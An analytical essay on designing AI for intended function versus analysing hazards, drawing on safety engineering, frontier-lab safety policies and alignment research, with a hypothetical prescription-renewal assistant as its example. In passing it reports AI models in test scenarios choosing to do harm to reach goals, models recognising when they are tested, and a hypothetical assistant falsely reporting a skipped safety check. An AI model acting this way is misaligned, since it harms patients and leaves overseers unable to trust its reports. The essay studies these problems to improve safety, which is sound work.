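# Designing for intended function versus designing against hazards in AI development

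## Function, failure and hazard

Engineers who design for intended function write down what a system should do, build it to do that, and judge it by how well it succeeds. Those who design against hazards list the conditions in which the system could lead to harm, then look for a way to prevent or limit each one. Nearly every serious project does some of both, but projects differ in whether the list of functions or the list of hazards comes first, who is responsible for each, and whether either can delay a release. Artificial intelligence (AI) projects differ in the same ways, though the field's terminology is less settled.

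Bruce Schneier's *The Security Mindset* (2008) gives a well-known statement of the contrast from computer security. Schneier recalls opening a toy ant farm with a friend and finding no ants, only a card to mail in for them. His friend was surprised that ants could be sent by mail, but Schneier was struck that the company would send live ants to anyone he named. He writes that good engineering involves thinking about how things "can be made to work", while the security mindset involves thinking about how they "can be made to fail". He attributes much bad security, including in voting machines and medical devices, to designers who are too busy making things work to notice how they can fail.

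Readers of his blog objected the same day. Several pointed out that good engineers think about failure all the time, and one recalled a book on the subject as required freshman reading. A commenter named Pat Cahalan drew a better distinction, saying that engineers mostly study unintelligent failures, such as a flood that changes the soil under a building, while security people study failures that an intelligent opponent deliberately causes. Emmett Shear, a programmer who had founded a company and also looked after its security, reported that he could do either kind of thinking but never both on the same day. This is only one man's anecdote, but if the two kinds of work compete for a person's attention, how an organisation divides them up probably matters.

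The ant farm is an odd example of failure, though, because a company that posts live ants to a stranger on request is doing what the card promises.

### What counts as a failure

Safety engineers define failure more strictly than Schneier does. Nancy Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2012), a standard work on accidents in complex systems, defines reliability as the probability that something satisfies its specified requirements over time and under given conditions. A failure occurs when it does not meet those requirements. A system's intended function is what its makers build it to do under stated conditions of use, and a requirement is one checkable part of that function.

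If a driver brakes too late and hits the car in front, Leveson argues, the brakes have not failed, because nobody designed them to stop a car in that distance. To fail is always to fall short of some requirement, written or assumed. Without a requirement, any behaviour is acceptable, so nothing can fail.

Engineers train a machine-learning component on examples rather than writing it line by line, and the examples serve as its specification. That specification will always be incomplete because no one can collect data for every possible combination of inputs, as the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) points out. For some inputs, there may therefore be no settled answer to whether the component failed. The same volume distinguishes verification, in which engineers check that they built the system to its specification, from validation, in which they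 check that it was the right system to build.

### Reliability and safety

Leveson defines safety as the absence of accidents, where an accident is an unplanned event that causes an unacceptable loss. A system can be reliable but unsafe, and her example is a chemical plant that reliably makes its product while releasing toxic material into its surroundings. Conversely, an operator who prevents an accident by departing from the written procedure has acted safely but unreliably.

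Improving a system's reliability sometimes makes it less safe, and vice versa. A stronger pressure tank ruptures less often, but when it does rupture, the pressure is higher and the damage is greater. The best protections against accidental detonation of a nuclear bomb also make the bomb less likely to detonate on command.

Leveson handles these conflicts by separating requirements from constraints. Requirements come from the mission, which for a chemical plant is to make chemicals. Constraints limit the acceptable ways of pursuing the mission, so the plant must make its chemicals without exposing bystanders to toxins. Designing for function is mostly work on requirements, and designing against hazards is mostly work on constraints. The distinction is less clear where safety is itself part of the mission, as Leveson acknowledges it is in air traffic control and health care. Even there, safety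 can conflict with other goals. Air traffic controllers also have to get more aircraft through, and one way to do that is to fly them closer together.

Leveson concludes that high reliability is "neither necessary nor sufficient for safety". Checking individual parts can still be useful. In a handbook on hazard analysis, Leveson and Thomas (2018) accept that examining components one by one worked well enough for the electromechanical machines of the past. They criticize its use for systems full of software, where the danger often lies in how sound parts interact.

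### The loss of the Mars Polar Lander

Leveson and Thomas use NASA's loss of the Mars Polar Lander in December 1999 as an example. The spacecraft was designed to slow down using the Martian atmosphere, a parachute and, finally, software-controlled descent engines. The software had to cut the engines immediately at touchdown to avoid damage, so the landing legs had very sensitive sensors to detect contact with the ground. These sensors also produced false signals when the legs unfolded during the descent. This was expected, but nobody included it in the software requirements, perhaps because the software was not supposed to be running at that stage. But the software engineers had decided to start it early to even out the load on the processor. The software registered the false signals as a landing and shut off the engines while the spacecraft was still 40 metres above the ground.

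Leveson and Thomas ask which components failed, and it is hard to name one. The sensors behaved as such sensors normally do, the engines stopped on command, and the software met its requirements. Starting the software early was a sensible way to spread the load. Each part would have passed a test against its own specification.

It is fair, in ordinary speech, to say that the requirements failed, and Leveson and Thomas do locate the flaw in the engineering process that produced the design. But anyone who says this has accepted most of their argument, because comparing parts with their requirements won't reveal a requirement that nobody wrote.

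Their account is more certain than the evidence allows. The lander sent back no data from its descent, so nobody can confirm what happened. The Mars Program Independent Assessment Team ran extensive tests and called the false signals the most probable cause. A review board whose findings appear in *Testimony Before the House Science Committee* also considered it plausible that the craft lost control, or met ground conditions beyond what its designers had allowed for. The case still works as an illustration, because the design flaw was real whether or not it destroyed the lander.

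In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe (2022) applies Leveson's argument to AI and discusses a similar case. In May 2016, a Tesla using Autopilot did not brake for a truck crossing a Florida highway, and the driver died. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's automated control system "was not designed to, and could not, identify the truck", so the system did not fail when measured against its design. The Board also faulted the design for letting the driver disengage from driving for long periods, a problem with how the car and driver worked together.

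### Hazards and losses

Engineers who want to catch such cases in advance need to start from something other than failure. Leveson and Thomas start from the loss, which they define as any outcome that stakeholders find unacceptable. Losses can include deaths, injuries, leaks of private data and failed missions. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss under some set of worst-case conditions in its environment.

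The worst case matters in that definition. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open, took in water and capsized, killing 193 people. *Engineering a Safer World* adds that a sister ship had crossed safely with its bow doors open a few years earlier. Both ships were in the same hazardous state, but the *Herald* was also in shallow water and moving so fast that people on the car deck had no time to notice the open doors and close them. Leveson and Thomas define hazards to include only what designers and operators can influence, such as whether a ship sails with its doors open, and not conditions like the depth of the sea.

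Leveson and Thomas do not count "brake failure" as a hazard, because it is only one possible cause of a hazard, and an analyst who lists it at the start may overlook the others. They also exclude an aircraft being in flight, because nobody wants to prevent flight, even though many accidents begin there. A hazard should be a state such as "aircraft violate minimum separation", which an engineer can restate as the constraint that aircraft must keep the minimum separation. Leveson and Thomas advise against starting with more than about seven to ten hazards, and against using the word "unsafe" in any of them, since the list is supposed to specify what "unsafe" means.

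### Other meanings of "hazard"

The word "hazard" has at least three other meanings in safety engineering and AI policy. The oldest comes from the international standards bodies. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for committees that write safety standards, defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm". Chlorine in a sealed tank is a hazard by that definition, whereas for Leveson and Thomas the hazard is chlorine outside the tank. The standards bodies' definition implies that every product contains hazards, so engineers try to reduce the risk to a level that society will tolerate. For Leveson and Thomas, a hazard is a state that the system should never enter, so engineers try to prevent it.

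MLCommons, a consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, uses "hazard" to mean a category of harmful content. Its safety benchmark sorts test prompts under headings such as violent crimes, hate and privacy. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, defines an "AI hazard" as an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident, so a near miss would count. Each usage suits its purpose, because a benchmark needs categories for its prompts and a body that tracks incidents needs events to record. But a complete list of content categories is not a complete list of system states, or the reverse.

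From here on, "hazard" means a state of the system, as it does for Leveson and Thomas, and any other use carries a label.

Besides intended use, the ISO/IEC guide requires attention to "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which is use that the supplier did not intend but that results from readily predictable human behaviour. For example, a patient who clicks "no side effects" to get through a form faster is misusing the form in this sense, though without malice.

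### An assistant that renews prescriptions

A hypothetical AI assistant can illustrate these terms. It reads a patient's record, asks the patient some questions, and then either renews a prescription or refers the patient to a doctor. Renewals go to a pharmacist, who dispenses the medicine.

Real systems come close to this. In Utah, an AI from the company Doctronic handles prescription renewals for about 190 common medicines, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026). In the first phase, a physician reviews every renewal before it reaches a pharmacy. The state has since gone beyond renewals with a pilot in which an AI issues first prescriptions for acne treatments, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

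Another Utah pilot, run by a company called Legion, covers maintenance drugs for psychiatric conditions, and its terms address both function and hazards. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy measures function by requiring physicians to agree with the AI in more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. As a safeguard against hazards, the system must also hand the patient to a human clinician at any sign of suicidality, mania or pregnancy, whatever the agreement rate. The agreement rate alone does not show what would have happened to the patients in the remaining one or two per cent. Doctronic partly answered that question for its own pilot by grading its system's disagreements with doctors by medical risk. The state's page on the *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports none above "minor-to-moderate" over about three months, during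 which a medical practitioner authorised every request.

The invented assistant's intended function is to renew a prescription that a doctor has already written, for an adult whose condition is stable and whose medicine is on an approved list, and to refer everyone else. The loss to prevent is the death or injury of a patient. Two hazards could lead to it:

- A patient has a valid renewal for a medicine that is no longer right for them.
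- A patient who depends on a medicine has no valid prescription for it when the supply runs out.

The Utah memorandum gives reasons to take both hazards seriously. It lists what a pharmacy's dispensing history can leave out: recent laboratory results, a new pregnancy, or a hospital note that stopped a medicine while the old prescription was still listed as active. It also cites an estimate that links about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States to patients not taking their medicines as prescribed. The estimate shows that going without medicine can be fatal, but not how common the second hazard is, because people stop taking medicines for many reasons besides a lapsed prescription.

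Avoiding one hazard can also make the other more likely, much as safety and throughput conflict in air traffic control. An assistant that referred every patient to a doctor would never produce the first hazard, but would produce the second whenever the doctor was slow to answer.

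## How AI developers organise their work around capability

A company that built the prescription assistant would probably adapt a general-purpose language model from a large developer and build a product around it, rather than train a model from scratch. Several groups would work on the assistant before any patient used it, each with its own idea of a good result. Any of them could consult a list of hazards like the one above, if the company had one.

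### From training objective to release

Training starts with an objective, a number that measures how far the model's output is from what the engineers want. Engineers call this number the "loss", a different meaning from "loss" in safety engineering, and adjust the model in small steps to reduce it. For a language model, the first objective is usually to predict the next word in a vast amount of text. Further training teaches the model to follow instructions. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers write detailed specifications of how a model should behave, which technical teams and data annotators then work from. The research team is responsible for training and succeeds when the loss falls or when raters prefer the new answers. With a hazard list, the team would know which situations the training data must cover,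 such as a record where a hospital has stopped a medicine but the old prescription still looks active.

Research and evaluation teams next run benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with known answers. Success means scoring higher than the previous model or a rival. But an average score, like the agreement rate in Legion's Utah pilot, does not show which errors are dangerous. Testers with a hazard list would sort the errors by the hazard each one leads to and write extra tests for rare but dangerous cases.

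Product managers then choose the measures for the finished application: how many renewals the assistant completes without a doctor, how long each takes, and how many patients come back. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, report that companies reward product teams for launching products and features. Good product numbers can hide a problem. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that flattered people too much, although early users had liked it. For the prescription assistant, a team working from a hazard list would also count the patients who ran out of medicine while waiting for a doctor. The ordinary measures would include these patients only as referrals.

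Senior managers decide whether to release a model. At the largest developers, they also review tests of dangerous capabilities, and company policy sets the safeguards that a given result requires. It is less clear who can block a release. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which outside experts grade AI companies, recommends that OpenAI end its leaders' power to override the company's Safety Advisory Group. The experts could not tell which body inside Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, can halt a release independently of executives. With a list of hazards, managers could ask who had dealt with each one and on what evidence.

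They would also need to check whether the evidence was about the same system that was released. Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that it made "very minor fine-tuning changes" to Gemini 3.1 Pro between the final safety tests and the release. The changes may well have been harmless, but a change that is minor by one measure can still be dangerous. Starting the Mars Polar Lander's software early had little effect on the processor, but it probably contributed to the loss of the spacecraft.

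Many people at every one of these steps think about harm. They still organise development around function, in the sense that function is what they measure, what the company rewards and what usually settles a decision. The evidence comes from research papers, interviews and the companies' own safety policies.

### What researchers said they valued

*The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2021) examines the 100 most-cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. The researchers read the abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion of each paper line by line and marked every quality that a sentence presented as desirable, annotating more than 3,500 sentences in all. They also recorded how each paper justified its project and whether it discussed possible harm.

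Performance appeared as a value in 96 of the 100 papers, generalisation (how well a method works on new data) in 89, quantitative evidence in 85 and efficiency in 84. Sixty-eight papers mentioned no need in society the work might serve, and only four made a rigorous case for one. Ninety-eight mentioned no possible negative effect, one raised the possibility and one discussed it.

The figure for negative effects is fairly reliable. Two people independently annotated 40 of the papers, and their chance-corrected agreement on this question was 0.79 out of a maximum of 1. Their agreement on the values in each paper was only 0.45, so the exact percentages for values are less reliable.

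It is harder to judge what the figures show about AI development. Birhane and colleagues deliberately chose influential papers, so the figures reflect what the field admires rather than what a typical researcher writes. Conference papers are also short, and a researcher who develops a faster optimisation method may have no particular hazard to report. Still, the research was closely tied to industry. Among the papers from 2018 and 2019, 79% had ties to companies through funding or the authors' employers, nearly double the share a decade earlier. Birhane and colleagues also argue that the field defines its main values in ways that favour people who already hold power. That argument depends more on a close reading of the texts than on the counts, so readers can accept the counts without accepting the argument.

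The sample ends in 2019, before general-purpose chatbots became products. *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025) builds on the same approach. Three of its authors used 100 abstracts to draw up a list of ten common values, starting with performance and novelty. Safety is not a separate value on the list. The closest entries are "integrity", which covers fairness, bias, privacy and ethics, and "society", which covers societal implications.

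### What practitioners reported

Between June and August 2022, Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 people at six firms, mostly for about an hour each. They spoke to 11 researchers, nine analysts or advisers, eight managers and two engineers, all of whom worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning.

The engineers and computer scientists said they tested function first, reviewing the code and measuring accuracy as they would for any other software. Tests for social and ethical risks were additional, and one engineer called them "bespoke for every project". People at four of the six companies said their employer had a formal ethics review team or programme, but where review was optional, only some teams used it. The reviewers often worked outside the product teams and could not always act on what they found. One researcher said a product team might like a safeguard but point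 out that it did not affect how the company measured the team's performance.

One product manager did not know whether researchers or product managers were responsible for checking that the data for adversarial tests were representative. A researcher said it was very difficult to get people "to write down a model of the entire system". That would be a serious obstacle to hazard analysis, because people have to agree on what a system is before they can list its dangerous states.

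The interviewers also spent about five minutes introducing each of two methods from safety engineering. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list the ways each part could fail and what would follow. In system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), they look for commands that would be unsafe in some context. Most interviewees liked the methods' structure, but one product manager said the methods were "so far from where our engineering culture is at". None of the interviewees had expertise in safety engineering, so their reactions are better evidence about engineering culture than about the methods.

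These are the views of people whose job is to find problems, and the researchers recruited them partly through their own contacts. A product manager who had turned down a safeguard might have said the risk was small and the delay expensive. The interviews also took place before ChatGPT, and about a year before the first large developer published a safety policy.

### What developers look for now

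By December 2025, twelve companies had published policies for managing severe risks from their most advanced models, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Nine of the twelve policies use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the company must strengthen its safeguards.

In February 2026, Ziosi and colleagues, a group led from the University of Oxford, compared current practice with each stage of standard risk management. They found that many developers' policies concentrate on what a model can do and tends to do, with less systematic attention to where people will use it and what tools and access it will have. They add that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

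The missing context matters a great deal in the prescription example. A model that answers a pharmacist's questions about drug interactions has the same abilities as one that issues renewals itself, but only the second can endanger a patient without anyone else making a decision.

The way developers decide what risk to accept has a similar gap. Ziosi and colleagues cite the American aviation rule that a failure which would prevent safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. AI developers usually name an ability that would trigger action, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon. This identifies a possible harm but not its likelihood, which depends on who has access to the model and what other obstacles they face.

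The review sorts problems by type and classes the neglect of misuse and deployment context as a shortcoming of implementation. This implies that people already broadly agree developers should cover both, and that the difficulty is in doing so. The review is a literature survey, not an audit, and it gives no count to support the word "most".

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), an independent assessment, scored the twelve policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score for identifying risks was 16%, and the highest was OpenAI's 32%. Nine companies monitored only two to four kinds of risk, and most did not explain why they had left out others. No company scored above 10% for having a way to discover kinds of risk it had not already thought of.

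The companies' low marks against aviation's standards are not surprising, because aviation had decades of accidents to learn from. The raters scored only what companies had promised in writing, and a company may do more or less than it promises. Their organisation, SaferAI, also helped write the policy of G42, which came third overall. Even so, a company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 47% for risk identification, so much of the shortfall is not due to a lack of scientific knowledge.

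The Future of Life Institute graded nine AI companies on risk assessment, using evidence up to June 2026 about their practices as well as their policies. The highest grade was a C+, which went to OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the maker of Claude. Four companies failed. The institute campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, so it may mark strictly. Its choice of indicators is more informative than the low grades. All six concern tests, trials or rewards for finding vulnerabilities. The institute grades risk identification separately, as part of a company's safety framework, so a developer could do well on "risk assessment" without a list of hazards. This suggests that some of the industry's critics also think about risk mainly in terms of testing.

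Figures on the resources companies give to safety are scarce. The Future of Life Institute asked companies how many technical staff worked mainly on safety research. Five companies answered its survey, but only Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave a number ("10+"). OpenAI and Anthropic described their teams without saying how large they were. OpenAI said its non-profit foundation will invest at least $1 billion within a year, with "AI resilience" as a core focus, but this gives little indication of how the company divides its own staff and computing power.

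### Why the pattern persists

Function is easier to measure than hazards. A team can run a benchmark on two versions of a model and see which scores higher. Someone estimating a hazard has much less evidence, and one researcher whom Rismani and colleagues interviewed said that you often cannot tell whether a risk is "10% likely, 90% likely". In a meeting about whether to delay a launch, the person with the benchmark score has an advantage over the person warning of a hazard.

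Prevented accidents are also invisible. If a reviewer insists that the assistant ask every patient about pregnancy and no baby comes to harm, the form visibly takes longer to fill in, but nobody can identify a baby whom the question protected. Interviewees said they had no rigorous way to find harms after a launch except through reports from users, journalists or outside auditors. Ziosi and colleagues add that many AI safeguards are too new to have a record of working in real conditions.

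Both problems also occur outside AI. An airline, for example, cannot identify the passengers its safety measures have saved. Rismani and colleagues note that safety engineering took hold in medical devices and cars alongside changes in regulation and within companies. The European Union and California have begun to place duties on AI developers.

A better reason for concentrating on capability is that a general-purpose model has no fixed use. Hazards are states of a whole system, and a model not yet built into a product is only part of a system. Its developer cannot list every pharmacy, school and bank that might adopt it, but can measure what it can do. Ziosi and colleagues accept that the classic methods of hazard analysis, which engineers developed for bounded and predictable systems, are hard to apply to general-purpose models. Several of the practitioners in 2022 had the same worry.

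This is a good argument for testing capabilities, but some companies should still analyse hazards. The company behind the prescription assistant knows which medicines are on its list, who its patients are and what the pharmacist will see. Large developers also sell their own products, and OpenAI knows a lot about how people use ChatGPT. Problems are more likely to arise at the boundary between companies. Ziosi and colleagues found no standard way to record what a product depends on, or who is responsible when one company uses another's model in its software. The model's developer may leave medical risks to the product company, while the product company assumes that the developer has tested for them.

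Finally, the companies are racing each other. According to the Future of Life Institute, by July 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to danger thresholds. Some had made a pause conditional on what competitors do. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies also measure their risks relative to competitors, which would allow standards to slip across the industry without any one company looking worse than the others.

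It is hard to say how much of the pattern is due to competition. Competition doesn't always discourage safety work, since airlines compete fiercely and a company whose product killed patients would lose customers. Developers may also have changed their pledges partly because they thought the old thresholds were badly set. But competition makes every delay expensive, and a hazard analysis that finds a serious problem will usually cause a delay.

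### Threat modelling as counter-evidence

Several developers also start from harm, through threat modelling, which in this field means working out plausible routes from an AI model to a catastrophe. The policies that METR collected describe how this leads to capability thresholds. OpenAI keeps a threat model for each category of risk that it tracks, and its Safety Advisory Group reviews and approves these models. Google DeepMind identifies the main foreseeable paths to severe harm, then sets its thresholds at the minimum abilities a model would need to follow them. Meta starts from catastrophic outcomes, writes scenarios that could produce them and asks whether its model would make any of those scenarios possible.

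This is close to what Leveson and Thomas recommend, since the analyst begins with an unacceptable outcome and works backwards. In these cases the developers chose which abilities to test by thinking about harm, though the tests may look like ordinary measurements of function.

The analysis is narrower than a full hazard analysis, though. It most often covers biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research, and it usually describes the model's abilities rather than the state of a wider system. A model could be far below every threshold and still renew the wrong medicine. The companies would reasonably reply that they wrote these policies to prevent catastrophes, but errors like this would then need a separate safeguard.

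A written threat model also needs people to act on it. Stelling and colleagues gave xAI their second-highest score for risk modelling, partly because it had published five concrete steps on the path to a biological or chemical weapon. The Future of Life Institute later found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, and no procedure that linked crossing a threshold to a decision about release.

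### Google DeepMind's four areas of risk

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, April 2025) is probably the broadest plan from a developer's own researchers. It is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), specifically systems that match the top one per cent of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. The researchers, nearly all at Google DeepMind, group risks by what drives them, because different drivers call for different remedies. They say that the groups overlap and do not cover everything. The examples in the table apply their definitions to the prescription assistant.

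| Area | Definition | Example | Covered in the plan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user deliberately gets the AI to cause harm, against the developer's intent | A dealer gives false answers to obtain pills for resale | Yes |
| Misalignment | The AI knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend | The assistant reports a safety check that it knows it skipped | Yes |
| Mistakes | The AI causes harm without knowing that it will | The assistant renews a medicine for a patient whose record omits her pregnancy | No |
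| Structural risks | Harm arises from many people, organisations or AI systems interacting, and changing any one of them would not have prevented it | Assistants at hundreds of clinics refer difficult cases to the same few specialists, and patients run out of medicine while they wait | No |

Shah and colleagues leave out structural risks because each one tends to need its own solution, often new norms or institutions that no single developer can create. They also leave out mistakes, which Google DeepMind (2025) calls "accidents" in its announcement of the paper. They argue that because mistakes involve no adversary, standard safety engineering such as testing can drastically reduce the risk, as it has for human mistakes. They consider severe harm much less likely from mistakes than from misuse or misalignment.

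"Severe" here means harm on a scale that significantly damages humanity, so the death of a patient would not qualify. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that severe harm from human mistakes is rare partly because their definition is so strict. The definition is defensible for their purpose, but it relies on someone else doing the standard safety engineering, and the interviews and ratings above give little reason to assume that AI companies routinely do it.

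The paper suggests four measures against mistakes: making the AI more capable, keeping it out of situations with extreme stakes, checking its actions with a separate safety "shield", and releasing it in stages. The first is designing for function, and it would help in some cases. A more capable assistant would misread fewer records and might ask about pregnancy when a record does not mention it. But a patient who does not yet know she is pregnant would still give it the wrong answer, and the people who design the service have to decide whether the assistant should renew her medicine without a test.

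## Does training a model to behave well make hazard analysis unnecessary?

Making a model more capable is one way to improve safety by designing for function. A more ambitious way is to make safety part of the function, so that the model avoids harm as routinely as it answers questions. Researchers call a model "aligned" when it behaves as its developers intend. Some writers are confident that ordinary training will produce such models, as the title of the essay *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* suggests. If they are right, developers might not need to list dangerous states at all. The argument has three premises:

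1. A model's intended function can include not causing harm.
2. Training can make the model perform that function reliably.
3. A system that performs such a function reliably is safe.

If all three hold, a separate search for hazards adds little.

The argument for relying on training deserves to be taken seriously because a hazard list covers only what the analysts thought of, whereas a model with good judgement might cope with a situation that nobody foresaw. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, attributes most foreseeable cases of unsafe behaviour to harmful values, limited knowledge or a lack of wisdom. A developer who could fix those flaws would therefore solve most of the problem.

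*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, describes an OpenAI experiment that gives an idea of what this could look like. The researchers devoted 5% of a model's reinforcement learning (training by reward) to conversations that rewarded 15 traits, such as truthfulness and caution about serious downsides. A comparison model got the same amount of training without those rewards. One test involved a request that few analysts would have listed as a hazard. A user who was about to stop taking a benzodiazepine, a type of sedative, asked only for some calming films. The comparison model recommended films, while the other model warned that stopping suddenly can cause seizures and urged the user to speak to a doctor or pharmacist.

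### What the intention leaves out

Developers can make avoiding harm part of a model's specification. Askell and colleagues rank safety, by which they mean not undermining human oversight, above ethics, and both above helpfulness. They add that being unhelpful is never automatically safe. This applies to the prescription assistant, since a patient can die if a prescription isn't renewed.

But an instruction to avoid harm is limited by which harms its author has in mind. A robotaxi that meets a situation it cannot handle may stop where it is to avoid a crash. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) cites 74 robotaxi incidents reported by the San Francisco fire department, many of which obstructed emergency crews. Nobody showed definitively that these delays hurt anyone, but a car blocking a fire engine is plainly dangerous. The designers meant to prevent harm,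 but they were probably thinking of collisions when they decided the car should stop.

Sometimes the specification itself is the problem. Koopman and Widen also describe a driving system that its makers had programmed to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles per hour, which is illegal. This behavior led to a recall, although the cars were working as intended.

The car industry has a standard for hazards that arise when nothing has broken. Engineers who follow the older ISO 26262 look for malfunctions and assume that the intended function is safe. ISO (2022) dropped that assumption in ISO 21448, *Safety of the intended functionality*. The specification may be incomplete, so a cruise control does not keep a safe distance from the car in front. Or the technology may not be good enough, so an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a car and brakes hard on a highway. ISO notes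 that such problems are especially relevant to machine learning.

Engineers using ISO 21448 sort driving scenarios by whether anyone knows about them and whether they cause hazardous behaviour. ("Hazardous" here describes a scenario, not a state of the system.) The same grid works for the prescription assistant:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | An adult with stable blood pressure asks for the usual tablets | A hospital has stopped a medicine, but the old prescription still looks active |
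| **Unknown** | A patient answers in a mixture of two languages, and the assistant copes | A clinic's new software drops allergy notes when it exports a record, and nobody at the company has noticed |

When engineers know that a scenario is hazardous, they estimate the risk and change the function until the risk is acceptable. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) lists better sensors, backup sensors and automatic emergency braking as examples of such changes. Unknown hazardous scenarios are harder to handle because engineers have to search for them with varied tests and argue statistically that the remaining risk is low. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024) explains this approach and also notes that the size of each box represents the number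 of scenarios in it, not the risk. A box with one common and deadly scenario may therefore matter more than a box with a thousand trivial ones.

ISO 21448 excludes cyberattacks and deliberate abuse, though it covers foreseeable misuse such as a driver falling asleep. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) observes that the standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk but no way to measure how many hazardous scenarios there are. ISO now lists the standard as due for revision. Despite these gaps, ISO 21448 shows that making the function itself safe still involves hazard analysis early in the process, because engineers' next task after specifying the function is to identify hazards.

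Training a model to behave well might prevent some harms that nobody anticipated, but it doesn't make hazard analysis unnecessary. AI developers, unlike car engineers, can try to train the system itself to use good judgement. Askell and colleagues mostly prefer this to strict rules because rules fail to anticipate every situation, and they keep firm rules mainly for cases where mistakes would be severe. A model that understood why it should avoid harm might notice the fire engine even if nobody had mentioned fire engines. But judgement needs information, and a model with good judgement still can't see a hospital note that never reached the patient's record. This approach also depends heavily on the training.

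### How far to trust the training

Good behaviour learned in training does spread to situations outside the training data. Jagadeesh and colleagues ran 53 tests of alignment and related behaviour that others had built independently of the training data. The model with the extra training did better on 44 of them, and its average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. A version trained without health or science conversations still improved on health tests, and a version trained only on health conversations improved on 17 of 19 tests about other things. Even *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay adapted from a document for Anthropic staff, says that most large language models are "pretty well aligned".

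It doesn't spread everywhere, though. Only 30 of the 53 results were statistically significant improvements, and three were significant declines. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that adding documents about well-behaved AI to a model's early training cut its misalignment score from 45% to 9%. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, a similar method helped on tests close to the training material but made no visible difference when the model acted as an agent. Training on documents is a different technique from rewarding good behaviour, so these results don't contradict Jagadeesh and colleagues, but they do mean that a developer has to check how far each kind of training carries over.

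Training a model to behave well can still depend on hazard analysis. In 2025, Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* described artificial scenarios in which a model could reach its goal only by doing harm. Models consistently chose to do harm, although Anthropic knew of no such case in real use. Its researchers then made training data aimed at this behaviour. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at the company, wrote in January 2026 that the rate had gone to "essentially 0" with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and stayed there. The training worked, but the researchers could not have aimed data at the behaviour if nobody had looked for it first.

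In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike calls the automated audits behind the measurements very imperfect. Some models show signs of recognising when they are being tested, though he thinks this had only a minor effect on the results. He also expects current methods to work less well once models do things that people can no longer follow.

Even if the assistant passed every test, that would not prove that it will never renew a medicine that a hospital has stopped, because the next record may be unlike all the earlier ones. A single such renewal would prove that it can make this mistake. If the test cases resemble real ones, many correct decisions do make frequent mistakes unlikely, but showing that rare mistakes are also unlikely takes a very large number of tests.

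Functional requirements and safety requirements differ in how many exceptions people will tolerate. A company that automates prescription renewals can accept sending one eligible patient in a hundred to a doctor, provided the doctor answers in time, but it can't accept harming one in a hundred. People usually describe a function by what the system can do and safety by what it must never do. Logically, that contrast is less sharp than it sounds, because "renew every eligible prescription" is as sweeping as "never renew an ineligible one", and no finite set of tests proves either.

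For simple software, engineers can sometimes replace testing with proof. A few lines of ordinary code can block every medicine that isn't on the approved list, whatever the model produces, and a programmer can check those lines completely. Nobody can check a large language model's billions of parameters that way. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) reports that many researchers doubt that watching a model's behaviour will ever give strong enough guarantees. This is one reason others study how models work internally.

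### Pressure towards the bad cases

Random testing is also unreliable when something is steering a system towards its rare bad states. Eliezer Yudkowsky made this argument in *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, a fictional dialogue published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2017. He imagines a program that accepts one kilobyte of input, which allows about 10²⁴⁰⁰ inputs, and 10¹⁰⁰ of them make it misbehave. Trying a billion random inputs per second would not find an input that causes misbehavior before the end of the universe, but a person who understands the program might find one on purpose.

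Yudkowsky thinks security is hard because of optimisation, meaning that any systematic pressure towards particular outcomes can push a system into states its designer did not imagine. A clever enemy, such as a dealer who wants pills to resell, would put this kind of pressure on the prescription assistant, but so would patients who mean no harm. Patients who find that mentioning dizziness gets them referred to a doctor will stop mentioning it, and some will tell their friends.

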